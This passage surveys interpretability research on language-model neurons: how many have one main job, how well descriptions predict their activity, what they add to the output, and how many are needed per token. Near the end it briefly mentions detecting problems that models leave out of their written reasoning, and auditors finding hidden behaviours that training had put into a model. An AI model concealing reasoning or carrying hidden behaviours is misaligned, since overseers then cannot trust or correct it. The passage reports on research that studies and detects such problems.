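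The 90% figure is less solid. Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as "one job". For example, whether the neuron has one job or is mixed depends on whether "voyages", "steam engines" and the *Titanic* count as one topic or three. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still says that individual neurons often respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts.

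Researchers can make "one main job" less subjective by testing whether a description predicts what a neuron does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this at Goodfire with another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

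Like the test of GPT-2's rules, that comparison is fairly easy. In a harder test, researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. The predicted values repaired 73% of the damage that replacing strong activations could repair. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions were badly wrong. But Tigges and colleagues found some neurons that were truly mixed, and their descriptions are less precise for weak activations than for strong ones.

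### What a neuron adds

Researchers usually label a neuron by looking at which texts activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what the neuron contributes to the model's output. Each neuron has one fixed vector. When the neuron is active, the model multiplies this vector by the neuron's value and adds the result to the token's current vector.

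One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the writer of the fourth Gospel, and it promotes "John" in both cases. The neuron looks mixed when judged by topic, because the two topics are unrelated. An automatic description based on the texts that activate it did not mention the name.

In a study for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not of neurons, so the same neuron could still add different concepts in different texts. The figure also doesn't measure how easily a person could predict when a neuron will be active.

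Researchers have found that facts are spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, but the neurons involved mostly represent related concepts. A fact can therefore be distributed and still be readable, although a full account of how the model recalls it will be long.

### From readable parts to a whole model

Even if every neuron had a good label, a reader would need to know how many neurons matter at once. Tigges and colleagues also tested this, using a *mixture of experts*, a model in which each layer has many groups of neurons and sends each token to only a few of them. For every token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen groups, or about 8%, and set the rest to zero. The model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

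This result concerns how few neurons the model needs, and a small set of neurons could still be impossible to interpret. In a reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models and set the same limit of 2.9% on the rise in loss. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number it needed was about twenty times as high:

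| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The reply also found that Goodfire's figure left out a group of neurons that processes every token. With that group included, the same method keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the required share to 12%.

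Neither figure tests Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately. The rising numbers matter to anyone who wants a complete account of a prediction, because ten-word descriptions of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token would take about 200 hours to read.

Shilov and colleagues estimate more directly how much the known groups explain. On held-out texts, their method found a group of at most 128 neurons that accounted for at least one layer's contribution in 10.3% of cases, compared with 3% for random groups. For 3.3% of the texts, one group accounted for twelve or more of the model's 32 layers. These results are far from an account of the whole model, though the true figures may be higher because the search covered only the last token of each text and may have missed many groups.

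The difference between understanding a model's parts and understanding the whole also helps explain how experts can disagree so sharply. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's internal workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%. That could be true even if 90% of neurons have one main function, because knowing that a neuron promotes the word "John" doesn't explain when the model will use that neuron or how other neurons will use its output.

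In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but had shifted over the previous year towards work with more immediate uses. This work includes finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting problems that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning.

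A partial reading of a model can be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model.
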